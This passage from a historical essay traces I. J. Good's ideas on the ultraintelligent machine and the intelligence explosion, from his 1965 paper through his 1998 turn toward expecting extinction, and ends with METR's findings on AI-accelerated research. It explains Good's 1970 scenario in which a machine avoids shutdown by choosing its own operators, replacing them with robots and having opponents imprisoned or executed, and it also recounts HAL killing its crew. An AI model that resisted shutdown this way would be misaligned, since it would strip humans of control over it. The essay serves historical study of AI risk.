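| With "bus" | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Without "bus" | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in about 5 sentences. They occur together in 30, so the association factor is 6 and the mutual information is 7.8 decibans. Finding "bus" in a sentence raises the probability of "fare" from 0.05 to 0.30 and the odds from 1:19 to 3:7. The odds increase by a factor of 8.1, which is a weight of evidence of 9.1 decibans.

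Mutual information is the same in both directions, but weight of evidence is not. "Fare" provides 11.3 decibans of evidence in favour of "bus". In his later survey *Weight of Evidence*, Good rejected the association factor and its logarithm as measures of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. For example, a factor of 1.5 can raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.75, but it would raise 0.9 to an impossible 1.35. In 1965, however, he wanted to know how strongly two things go together, and a symmetrical measure suits that well.

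If the index terms provide independent information, the system can add up their contributions:

log P(D | all the terms) = log P(D) + I(D : first term) + I(D : second term) + …

Suppose one customer in a thousand wants a certain document, so log P(D) is −30 decibans. Two terms worth 10 and 13 decibans bring the total to −7, a probability of 0.2. A third term worth 10 would bring it to +3, an impossible probability of 2, so the terms cannot all be independent.

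Good's remedy was to subtract what the terms have in common. His appendix defines an *interaction* for three events, which here measures how far the evidence two terms give together about the document falls short of the sum of their separate contributions. If that is 4 decibans for the first two terms, their total falls from −7 to −11 and the probability to 0.08. Larger groups of terms need further corrections, but nobody could collect enough data to estimate them all, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. Good suggested that the brain gets around this by using subassemblies shared by several assemblies to register such combinations as they occur.

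Some useful associations would be missing from any sample. A person who has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can still tell that they are associated, because "ferry" resembles "bus", which goes with "fare". This is the problem of estimating the probability of something that has never happened. Good had worked on it since the war and considered it one of the main difficulties in building the machine, so his theory of probability had a place in the design.

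### Causes instead of associations

The firing of one assembly does more than provide evidence about the next, since it helps to cause it. Good therefore considered measures from his earlier work on causation. One of them, which he wrote as Q, is the tendency of F to cause E:

Q(E : F) = log [(1 − P(E | not F)) / (1 − P(E | F))]

The measure compares the chance that E fails to happen without F to the chance that E fails to happen with F. It equals the weight of evidence against F if E does not happen. Good illustrated it with a firing squad in which each of two marksmen independently has a 0.9 probability of killing the victim. One marksman's shot cuts the chance of survival from 1 to 0.1, which is 10 decibans, and the other's cuts it from 0.1 to 0.01, which is another 10.

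Calculated from the table of words, Q for "bus" as a possible cause of "fare" is the logarithm of 0.978/0.7, or 1.5 decibans. Good slightly preferred a variant called K, which replaces P(E | not F) with P(E) and gives 1.3 decibans.

Counts like these cannot establish a cause, because both words may appear simply because people are writing about travel. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, therefore uses probabilities from an intervention, in which somebody sets the cause directly, so that whatever normally produces it has no influence. He also prefers a simpler measure, P(E | F) − P(E | not F), which adds up correctly when one cause has several mutually exclusive effects, such as a pass and a distinction in an exam. But with the marksmen, it gives 0.9 for one and 0.09 for the other. Good's measure fits his problem better, because he needed to combine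 many causes of a single effect, the firing of the next assembly.

It would be hard to tell from behaviour whether a brain used K or mutual information. In both versions, Good added a contribution from the central control that depends on how likely the assembly was to fire anyway. The total is then −log(1 − P(E | F)) for K and log P(E | F) for mutual information. Both totals rise with P(E | F), so they rank the candidates for the next thought in the same order, and only measurements inside the brain could show which one it used.

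### The design and present neural networks

Good was right about the general kind of machine. Today's language models are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware. They learned to handle meaning from experience, without anyone first solving the problems of semantics. He also expected his machine to be able to use an ordinary computer and a large retrieval system, and many language models can now run programs and search the web.

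One of Good's suggestions for document retrieval came close to latent semantic analysis, a now-standard method that researchers developed in the late 1980s. He proposed a table of how often each word occurs in each document, with the counts converted to logarithms and adjusted for how common each word and document is. The table's eigenvectors, which pick out its main patterns, would then give every word and document a list of numbers, and similar lists would indicate relevance. Good thought the calculation would be exceedingly long. Language models also represent words as lists of numbers, although they learn these during training.

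He also thought that designers could make up for a lack of ingenuity with size, so that a carelessly designed machine of 10¹³ components might be at least as good as a well-designed one of 10⁹. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 10¹² adjustable weights. Good did not say what he would count as a component, and a weight is more like a connection than a neuron. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights at each step, or one in 31. That is very close to Good's thirtieth of the cortex, but only by coincidence, since its engineers were trying to save computation.

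Good did not have an effective way to train such a network. In his scheme, a connection tends to grow stronger when it helps to fire a neuron, and the teacher's rewards and punishments guide the machine as a whole. This provides little information about whether a connection deep in the network helped or hurt the final answer. *Backpropagation*, which became widely known in the 1980s, solves this by working backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Good thought changes to the connections should be random and rare, because a network with much of its machinery in use would otherwise change too quickly.

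He also expected the machine to be taught more like a child than language models are. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Reinforcement usually comes later, as with DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 model that its developers rewarded for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Good thought that most of the struggle would be building a machine as intelligent as an ape, because a baby's first grasp of the world seemed to him more remarkable than anything it learns afterwards, but language models learned to write essays without first learning to find their way round a room.

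The subassemblies have no close counterpart in most language models. A model reciting π can access the last six digits directly, through a mechanism called attention, so it does not depend on fading traces of them. Some networks do carry forward a fading memory, which is closer to Good's idea, but that memory need not consist of separate groups of neurons. Language models also lack a central control that lets one assembly dominate at a time. Good's machine would have kept learning as long as it ran, perhaps with periods of rest to consolidate what it had learned, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it.

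The success of neural networks therefore supports Good's choice of machine much more than his theory of the brain. He expected the subassembly theory to explain part of the machine's behaviour. Engineers instead built working networks before anyone could explain in detail what their parts were doing, and researchers are still trying to find out.

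## The film 2001 and Good's public warnings, 1965–1970

Few people outside computing probably read Good's 1965 paper, but his argument reached a much larger public through the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was then working with the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Good also contributed to the film, though his role was smaller and less certain than people often assume. In 1970 he published his own warning, explaining how people might lose control of the ultraintelligent machine.

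### The interview for the film

In *2001* a computer called HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and kills four of its five astronauts. The film is also about intelligent life elsewhere, and Kubrick feared that audiences would expect bug-eyed monsters, so he planned to open with about ten minutes of experts discussing the subject seriously. According to Film Stories' *Stanley Kubrick*, Kubrick's assistant Roger Caras wrote to 21 scientists, philosophers and theologians in 1966, asking them to answer questions on camera. Frederick Ordway, the film's scientific adviser, helped choose them.

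Good was one of the 21. In *2001*, an article for the Independent on Sunday, Barnes reported that Good suggested telepathy as a possible next stage in human evolution and thought that computers might have personality traits. Nearly forty years later, Good stood by what he had said. He complained that his Windows 98 computer "tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly", behaviour that would be called neurotic in a person.

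Kubrick never used the interviews. He said that he dropped the prologue straight after the first screening for the studio's executives, while his later assistant Anthony Frewin put it down to the film's length. Frewin later searched for the footage, hoping to include it on a DVD, but found only transcripts that Kubrick's secretary had prepared for the editing. He published these in 2005 as *Are We Alone?* Hunt (2006), in *Are We Alone?*, a blog post about the book, calls the films lost, but Frewin thought they were probably sitting in a laboratory under the wrong label. (The introduction to Barnes's article promises "never-seen-before footage", though the article itself describes only the transcripts.)

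### How much Good contributed to HAL

The transcript is good evidence that Good gave an interview, but there is less evidence for the common claim that he advised Kubrick on computers. Van der Vat wrote in his obituary of Good that Kubrick consulted him because of his 1965 writings. This is plausible, since Good was at Oxford while Kubrick was making the film near London, and both men were keen chess players. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences elected Good a member in 1995, which fits the story but adds no detail. No account of what Good told Kubrick seems to have survived.

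By contrast, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), left a filmed recollection of his own part. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, he remembered doubting that the talking computers of the future would "understand what they're saying very well".

Other interviewees had ideas similar to Good's remark about personality traits. Scraps from the Loft reproduces extracts from eleven of the interviews, which Jerome Agel had printed in a 1970 book about the film. Good's is not included. The physicist Gerald Feinberg suspected that the mental diseases of machines might be easier to treat than those of people, and imagined one computer acting as psychiatrist to another. F. C. Durant of the Smithsonian Institution thought that machines with feelings might develop neuroses and need rest periods. The interviewer probably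 put the same questions to several people. If so, the idea of a disturbed computer came from the film-makers as much as from Good, and there is no good reason to credit him with HAL's character or breakdown.

Barnes links Good's remark about telepathy to the end of the film, where the human body becomes redundant. This link is also doubtful, because Clarke had already ended a novel, *Childhood's End* (1953), with children merging into a single mind and leaving their bodies behind.

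Clarke named Good in the novel of *2001*, published the same year as the film. He described HAL as the product of a breakthrough in the 1980s, when Minsky and Good had shown how neural networks could be generated automatically to suit any learning program. Engineers could then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, without ever knowing the details of the result. This resembles the large, partly random network that Good had proposed to train like a child. Minsky had also worked on neural networks and built an early simulator, but he was an odd choice to credit with this breakthrough. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple Perceptrons, which helped turn researchers away from neural networks.

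The passage shows that Clarke knew of Good's work, but it is weak evidence that Good advised on the film. Clarke was reading Good and might well have named him even if Kubrick had never met him.

### Playing with fire

Good also wrote for general readers. In 1965 he introduced the game of Go to readers of the weekly *New Scientist* and also published an article called "Logic of Man and Machine". His best-known remark from this period is that in building an ultraintelligent machine "we will be playing with fire". He added that people had done so before, and that fire had "helped keep the other animals at bay".

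Clarke quoted this in his 1968 Playboy essay *The Mind of the Machine* without saying where Good had written it. One of the 1965 articles is a likely source, but that is only a guess.

Clarke replied that when the machine arrives "we may be the 'other animals'", and invited his readers to look at what had happened to those animals. This is a strong objection, because fire helped people only in that they could use it and other animals couldn't. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at using nearly everything, including other machines. Good's comparison with fire works only if people remain the ones who use the machine, and Clarke was questioning whether they would.

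### Clarke's essay in *Playboy*

Clarke's December 1968 essay in *Playboy* probably introduced more people to the intelligence explosion than anything Good had written, because the magazine sold millions of copies a month. Clarke described a "chain reaction" in which machines improved themselves over a few computer generations, each perhaps lasting only a few months. He named Good as a scientist who had thought a great deal about the matter, and reported Good's belief that the survival of civilization might depend on building such a machine.

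He then quoted Good's line that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need make", but left out the condition that the machine be docile. Without that condition, Good appears to promise that all problems will be solved.

Clarke picked out "need" as the important word. He wrote that necessity had driven nearly everyone who had ever lived, and that the machine would force people to ask what life was for once necessity had gone. Most of the essay is about work and leisure. Clarke thought society would have to plan for "full unemployment", and that boredom would replace war and hunger as the great enemy.

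Clarke also asked how many people an automated world would need. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had once told him there was no point in having more people than one could get to know in a lifetime, which Clarke put at between 10,000 and 100,000. He allowed generously for duplication and special talents and arrived at a million. The world already had more than three billion people. If the machines thought a million was the limit, he wrote, they might order euthanasia for anybody with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary.

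Clarke acknowledged the danger. He imagined people surviving as a rather rare species that no longer dominated the planet. He also quoted Minsky, who doubted whether people could keep control of such machines "assuming that we would want to", and Clarke called that last phrase ominous. Good had published both confidence and doubt about control, but a reader of Clarke would have credited him only with the confidence and thought the doubt was Minsky's.

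### The proposal for an association

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and used this history to predict what would come next. He expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, apparently in about 1993 or 1994. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, so in eight years he had postponed the date by about fifteen.

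Good wanted somebody to start an association to consider the machine's dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a history of early warnings, quotes the proposal at some length. Good argued that even if there was only a small chance the machine would come soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. If he did expect the machine in the early 1990s, that would have left more than ten years to put them into practice.

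In 1965, Good had relied on a docile machine to tell people how to control it. Now he wanted people to work on the problem first.

His reasoning about small chances can be illustrated with his own valuation of the machine. In 1965 he had suggested that it might be worth a "megakeynes", or £10¹⁷. Suppose that a machine out of control would do the same amount of harm, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of somebody building one soon. If the association's discussions made the machine just one part in a million more likely to be docile, they would be worth

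0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁷ = 2 × 10⁹

or £2,000 million, far more than any association would cost. (The 2 is there because the difference between the good outcome and the bad one is two megakeynes.)

The weakness of this argument is that nobody could measure an effect of one part in a million, or even be sure it was in the right direction. If the discussions mainly persuaded more people to build the machine, they might do harm, and the same huge numbers would then count against the association. Still, what Good was asking for would have taken little effort, and finding out whether any safeguards looked workable could have affected whether it was wise to build the machine at all.

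Good also mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", based on international cooperation by computer. The scheme resembles the summit conference of machines in his 1962 essay.

### Why unplugging the machine may fail

In 1951 Turing had already mentioned switching off the power. In a gloomier talk that year, quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control". By 1970 the idea of switching off the power was common enough for Good to attribute it to "some people". He answered that it was "not as simple as that".

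In the film, HAL reads the lips of two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it, and then starts killing the crew. The survivor disconnects it. Good's machine acts more gradually. It first recommends who should operate it, selecting older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs, and advises that they should have good salaries. Next it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, and later, if necessary, has them imprisoned or executed.

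The plan works because a switch is only as reliable as the people in charge of it. When the machine recommends its first operators, people could still easily turn it off, but advice about staffing gives them little reason to. Once the robots have taken over, people have an excellent reason to turn the machine off but can no longer reach the switch. Choosing older men is shrewd because an operator who is about to retire on a good salary loses little when a robot replaces him, so he is unlikely to object.

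One objection is that a plan with so many stages gives people many chances to notice. If each of five stages had an independent 30 per cent chance of alarming people enough to switch the machine off, it would get through all five only 17 per cent of the time. But the stages are not independent. People who have accepted the machine's choice of operators are more likely to accept its next suggestion, especially if its advice has been good so far. People also have less chance to act on their alarm in the later stages, because by then the machine controls more of the means of stopping it.

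Good's scenario requires people to follow the machine's advice habitually. He had wanted this in 1962, when he hoped that governments would listen to the machines on politics and economics. The more useful the machine became, the more influence it would have over how it was supervised.

Governments might also be unwilling to switch off a machine they still controlled. Muehlhauser quotes the writer Cade, who argued in 1966 that a country led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the world. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, while giving it all the information would amount to handing over the government. On this view, a country that switched off its machine would lose an advantage that its rivals still had.

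Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Feinberg had been less worried in his interview for the film. He hoped that the superintelligent machine would not literally be "mankind's last invention", and thought that machines had only the motives that people gave them. But such a motive can be enough to start Good's scenario. A machine whose only aim is to cure patients will cure nobody while it is switched off, so it has a reason to choose operators who will leave it on.

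The comparison with politicians shows how hard the task would be. People watch politicians through elections, courts and newspapers, and the people who run these are about as clever as the politicians. An ultraintelligent machine would be much cleverer than anyone watching it, and in Good's scenario it is already influencing who watches it.

### A world with nobody in it

Good also considered what would follow if the machines took over and people died out. The machines' society might remain complex and interesting, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a utility of zero. He thought it preferable to many past societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, because he considered the utility of those societies negative.

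Suppose that in a miserable society of a hundred people, 95 have lives worth −1 each and five have lives worth +10 each. The total is −45, so a zombie world, worth zero, would be better. But if people could instead have a future in which most lives were worth living, a zombie world would deprive them of it. The zombie world is also worth zero only if the machines have no feelings, and Good had allowed in 1962 that they might feel pleasure and pain. Their society could then be much better or much worse than an empty world.

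### What readers noticed

The 1970 paper did attract attention, but for its history of computing. In describing the early generations of computers, Good mentioned a classified British machine for breaking ciphers. Brian Randell later came across this hint. According to Ward, Randell was writing a series of papers on early computers, using material left over from research on Percy Ludgate, who had designed a mechanical computer by 1908. He looked into the wartime work only because someone asked why he had written so little about Turing.

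Randell told Computer Weekly (*One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*) that, as far as he knew, this was the first public revelation of Colossus. Good had not named the machine, but Donald Michie was willing to. The name had appeared in public in 1966, presumably by coincidence, as the title of D. F. Jones's novel about a supercomputer that takes control of the world. Randell published his findings, quoting people who he was sure had no right to tell him what they did. In *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (Randell, 1972), he concluded that several of Britain's post-war computer projects originated in the wartime machines.

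Good's proposal seems to have had no such effect. Nobody appears to have founded the association by Good's date of 1980. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, writing on what he called the "ignorance explosion", repeated almost word for word Good's 1965 claim that survival depended on building the machine early, but he changed "depends" to "may depend" and added that the machine might instead take over. Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion may have been the first to cite the 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligent machines.

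## Good's later change of view

In 1998, 28 years after publishing his 1970 warning, Good wrote in a short autobiography for an award that he now suspected the ultraintelligent machine would bring extinction instead of survival. Barrat, who published the passage in 2013, called this a "U-turn". Good did withdraw his old advice, but it is less clear what else he had changed his mind about.

### Machine intelligence in the Virginia years

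Good kept up with machine intelligence after he moved to Virginia. In 1967, according to the curriculum vitae hosted by Virginia Tech, he evaluated Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department for the British Science Research Council. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* includes his 1969 and 1974 analyses of games between chess programs and a paper applying dynamic probability to computer chess. He also shortened his 1970 warning for a university magazine, under the title "Computers in the future: for better or worse", and published a paper on ethical machines in 1982.

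He also defended the idea that a machine could think as well as a person. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine, which follows such rules, must therefore miss a truth that a person can see. If Lucas was right, no machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity, so Good's ultraintelligent machine was impossible. Good replied in 1967 and published a two-page note, "Gödel's theorem is a red herring", in 1969.

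### What he told Banks

Banks recorded his interview with Good on 23 December 1993 and published it in 1996. In it, Good described the 1965 paper as an article about neural networks and his subassembly theory of the mind. He said he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine. He added that designers did not have to choose between the two. Evolution "doesn't have to choose when a compromise works better", he said, and brains have a parallel structure but also use language and reasoning.

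Good still liked the idea of connecting artificial neurons by tiny radios, which would save an enormous amount of wiring. In 1965 he had wanted such a network to learn by improving the tuning between neurons. He now suggested making the signals stronger or weaker according to how much the neurons used them.

Good did not mention an intelligence explosion, docility or human survival. He came closest to discussing the control of technology in a joke about the Pythagoreans, who are supposed to have killed a man for revealing that the square root of 2 is irrational. He called their secrecy "one of the earliest cases of a ban on new technology".

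Good's silence about the dangers is only weak evidence that he had not yet changed his mind, because Banks did not ask about them and moved straight on to Good's time in Princeton. If a man who had come to expect extinction would mention it in one such interview out of ten, Good's silence lowers the odds that he had already changed his mind by a tenth, or less than half a deciban. He could easily have changed his mind before the interview or after it.

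By this time Good had pushed back his forecasts again. In the novel of *2001*, Clarke had dated Good's breakthrough in neural networks to the 1980s. According to a footnote to the IEEE Computer Society's profile of Good, he had since wished Clarke had written "1990s", even if this meant postponing the space odyssey to 2011. He also admitted to Banks that he had once thought a single computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

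### The 1998 statement

The award was the Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. The organisers asked Good for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He submitted one, but no one read it out at the ceremony.

Barrat learned of Good's change of view when he visited Blacksburg after Good's death. He asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant since about 1980, whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion, and whether a computer could save the world again. She said that Good had changed his mind about the explosion. It took her a while to remember the occasion, but on Barrat's last day she gave him a copy of the biography.

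In the passage that Barrat printed, Good wrote about himself in the third person. He quoted the sentence about the survival of man that opened his 1965 paper and explained that he had written it during the Cold War. He then wrote that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". His next sentence was "He thinks we are lemmings", an allusion to the popular but false belief that lemmings follow one another over cliffs.

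He ended with another remark, that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". A *deus ex machina*, or "god from the machine", was a god lowered onto the ancient stage by crane to resolve the plot. Good's joke reverses the Book of Genesis by having people create the god. He did not say whether the likeness would be a good thing. A machine made in our image might share our values, or it might be as competitive as the governments that paid for it. Good seems more likely to have meant the second, because the remark comes straight after the one about lemmings.

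Barrat marked only one omission, just before the quotation from the 1965 paper, and added a few words in brackets. The rest appears continuous.

### How far to trust it

At Bletchley Park Good used to insist that "what is not checked is wrong", a rule he called Good's law. The 1998 statement is a problem by this standard, because nobody except Barrat seems to have published the document. Anyone who quotes the passage is relying on his transcription of Pendleton's copy.

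Other copies may well exist. Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew of the biography, but if Good submitted it, somebody at the Computer Society presumably received it. Good also kept careful records of his work, numbering almost everything he wrote and even a leaflet advertising a journal that had printed one of his papers. He told Banks that Virginia Tech's library had bound copies of his papers, which ran to 8,932 pages by 1990. The Computer Society's profile doesn't include the passage, but that is weak evidence, because the honours listed there stop at 1990 and the text was probably written before the award.

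The statement is probably genuine. Good's curriculum vitae confirms that he received the award in 1998, and its humour is similar. In it he wrote, also in the third person, that he had declined to be "Most Admired Man of the Decade" because he regarded another honour as "good enough". Pendleton looked after his paperwork for thirty years, so she was well placed to have an authentic copy.

Barrat had a reason to welcome the passage, because he was writing a book about how artificial intelligence might end the human era. But it also surprised him, because he had always grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Barrat makes mistakes about dates and machines elsewhere in the chapter, which is a reason to want to see the original, though such mistakes are less likely when copying out a few sentences.

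Pendleton's memory adds less evidence than it seems to. She may have remembered the biography itself rather than anything Good told her, in which case her memory is largely not separate evidence. Her remark also differs from the biography. Barrat reports her saying that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but the passage in the biography is about what the machines would do to people.

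Good could also have been joking, at least partly. He was a perfectionist who supervised how Pendleton sealed and stamped the first paper she mailed for him, so he probably didn't write the biography carelessly, but he might have meant it playfully. He enjoyed things like swapping one word in a famous sentence. However, he also gave a serious reason for the swap, and his 1970 warning shows that the subject had worried him for decades.

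### A reversal or a shift in the odds

Barrat's "U-turn" fairly describes the change in Good's advice, since nobody who expects a machine to cause extinction would recommend building it early. But the contrast is less sharp across Good's writing as a whole. He had named extermination as a possible result in 1959, and in 1970 he described how a machine might stop people from switching it off. Barrat discusses neither passage in his chapter.

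On the other reading, Good had always thought the machine might be a blessing or a disaster, and by 1998 had come to think disaster more likely. This change could have been small. If a docile machine would do as much good as an uncontrolled one would do harm, building it makes sense only if the probability of docility is above 0.5. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 would therefore reverse Good's advice, yet it would take only 0.7 decibans of evidence against docility, about the smallest change he thought a person could notice.

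His wording suggests he had moved further than this. If "cannot prevent" means a probability of about 0.05 that people would keep control, a fall from 0.7 takes about 16 decibans of evidence. That is a large change, but evidence can produce it because Good had never ruled out disaster.

Good's friend Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician, told Barrat that late in life Good had raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1. No evidence can produce that change through Bayes' theorem, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. A person who starts at zero has to decide that the zero was a mistake. According to Barrat, Good made the change so that he could learn from new evidence. His change of view about the machine did not require him to replace his starting point.

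Good was also less certain of extinction than of losing control. He wrote that he "suspects" extinction, but that we "cannot" prevent a takeover. The two claims are consistent because machines that took over might let people live. For example, if the probability of a takeover is 0.95, and the probability that people then die out is 0.6, the probability of extinction by this route is 0.57, which is high enough to suspect extinction but not to be sure of it.

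### The end of the Cold War

Good's reference to the Cold War suggests another reason for withdrawing his advice. The case for building the machine early depended on how dangerous the world was without it, and by 1998 nuclear war seemed less likely.

Whether building the machine is the better bet depends on the danger from other causes as well as from the machine. Suppose a machine built now has a 0.7 probability of being docile and permanently removing every other danger, and otherwise destroys everyone. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 3 per cent, people who never build it have only a 0.22 probability of surviving for fifty years, so building it is the better bet. If the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, they have a 0.90 probability of surviving without it, so building it is the worse bet over that period.

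By 1998 people had also survived for 33 years without the machine that they were supposed to need early. With a yearly danger of 3 per cent, the probability of lasting that long is 0.37, and with 0.2 per cent it is 0.94. Surviving therefore adds about 4 decibans to the case for the lower figure. (This is open to dispute, because if people had died out, nobody would have been left to do the calculation.)

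Good did not make this argument, and it cannot be the whole explanation. It would explain why he thought the machine was unnecessary, but not why he also wrote that the machine would take over.

### International competition

Good's view of international rivalry changed more clearly. In 1962 he expected rival American and Russian machines to merge, and in 1970 he still hoped for international cooperation by computer. By 1998 he expected a machine takeover because he thought competition between countries would prevent people from keeping control.

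He did not explain how, but he may have had a standard argument in mind. Suppose two countries are building such a machine, and each can either be careful or hurry. Being first with a machine under control is worth 10, and being second is worth 2. If the machines take over, both countries get nothing. The probability of a takeover is 10 per cent if both are careful, 30 per cent if one hurries and 50 per cent if both do. A country that hurries while its rival is careful always comes first; otherwise, each is equally likely to.

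| | If the rival is careful | If the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being careful | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Value of hurrying | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Each country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry, and each gets 3 instead of the 5.4 it would have got if both had been careful. The probability of a takeover rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Fear of coming second is enough to cause this, even if neither government is stupid or wants a disaster.

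But the result depends on how much worse it is to come second. If the countries agreed to share the benefits, so that coming second was worth 8, being careful would be worth 8.1 against a careful rival and 5.6 against one that hurried. Hurrying would be worth only 7 and 4.5 respectively, so both countries would be careful. They would still have to trust each other to share, and each would need a way to check what the other was building. Good may have been right to think such an agreement unlikely, but he gave no reason to think it impossible, and competition alone does not justify his word "cannot".

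### What may not have changed

Nothing in the 1998 passage contradicts Good's argument for the intelligence explosion. He did not suggest that machines would be unable to design better machines, or that the improvements would eventually stop. He seems to have assumed that machines would become powerful enough to take over. But that is weak evidence that he still believed in the explosion, because machines could also take over after a long period of slow improvement.

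The passage also does not contradict Good's 1965 claim, which applied only if the machine was docile. By 1998 he apparently still accepted that claim but expected the machine not to be docile.

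## How the argument has fared since 1993

While Good was coming to expect human extinction, other writers were rediscovering his 1965 paper, and they made its argument one of the best known in the debate about artificial intelligence. By 2026, researchers could test part of the argument on data from a company that builds AI systems.

### How the paper found its readers

Vernor Vinge did most to revive the argument. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Clarke in *Playboy*, Vinge kept Good's proviso about docility, but he thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the argument. That criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, but it overlooks Good's other writing, which discussed extermination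 in 1959 and the machine executing its opponents in 1970.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which made the intelligence explosion its main subject. The process also became known as "recursive self-improvement". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularizing the term, and perhaps inventing it, in work that extended Good's argument.

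The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument to a much larger readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He quoted Good's passage with the proviso intact, and put the question of speed into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If a better machine doubles the effort but the next improvement is three times as hard, progress slows to two-thirds of its earlier rate. Bostrom had no measurements of either quantity, so he could use the formula only to identify what people needed to find out.

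### Good's dates

Good's own forecasts have all passed their dates.

| Where he made it | Forecast | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 lecture | A really useful artificial brain in about 13 to 30 years (1972–89), if anyone succeeded within a century | Small neural networks were learning to read handwritten digits |
| 1962 essay | The explosion in 1978 | The chess master David Levy beat the best chess program and won a ten-year-old bet |
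| 1965 paper | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by 2000 | IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, but could only play chess |
| 1970 paper | Safeguards thoroughly discussed by 1980, and the machine in about 1993 or 1994 | Nobody seems to have founded his association, and Vinge did not expect the machine before 2005 |

This poor record is only weak evidence against the argument, which concerns what happens once somebody has built the machine. The 1965 forecast itself was not very wrong. If "more probable than not" meant 0.6, Good gave a probability of 0.4 to the machine not being built in time, which is what happened. A sceptic who put the chance of the machine at 0.1 gave that outcome 0.9. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.25, or about 3.5 decibans.

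No machine had met Good's definition by 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, accepted that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But an intelligence explosion could begin before any machine surpassed everyone at everything, if machines sped up the design of better ones. Anthropic's researchers were by then using the company's Claude models for much of their work, so it was possible to look for this effect.

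### The pace of research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave access to its internal data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also looked at Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, its spending on computing, its staff numbers and how much its staff used AI.

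METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

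The interval understates the uncertainty because the answer also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

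The acceleration could have causes other than machines designing better machines. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. It based this judgement on data and interviews, since nobody could run the same company for a year without AI and compare the results. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

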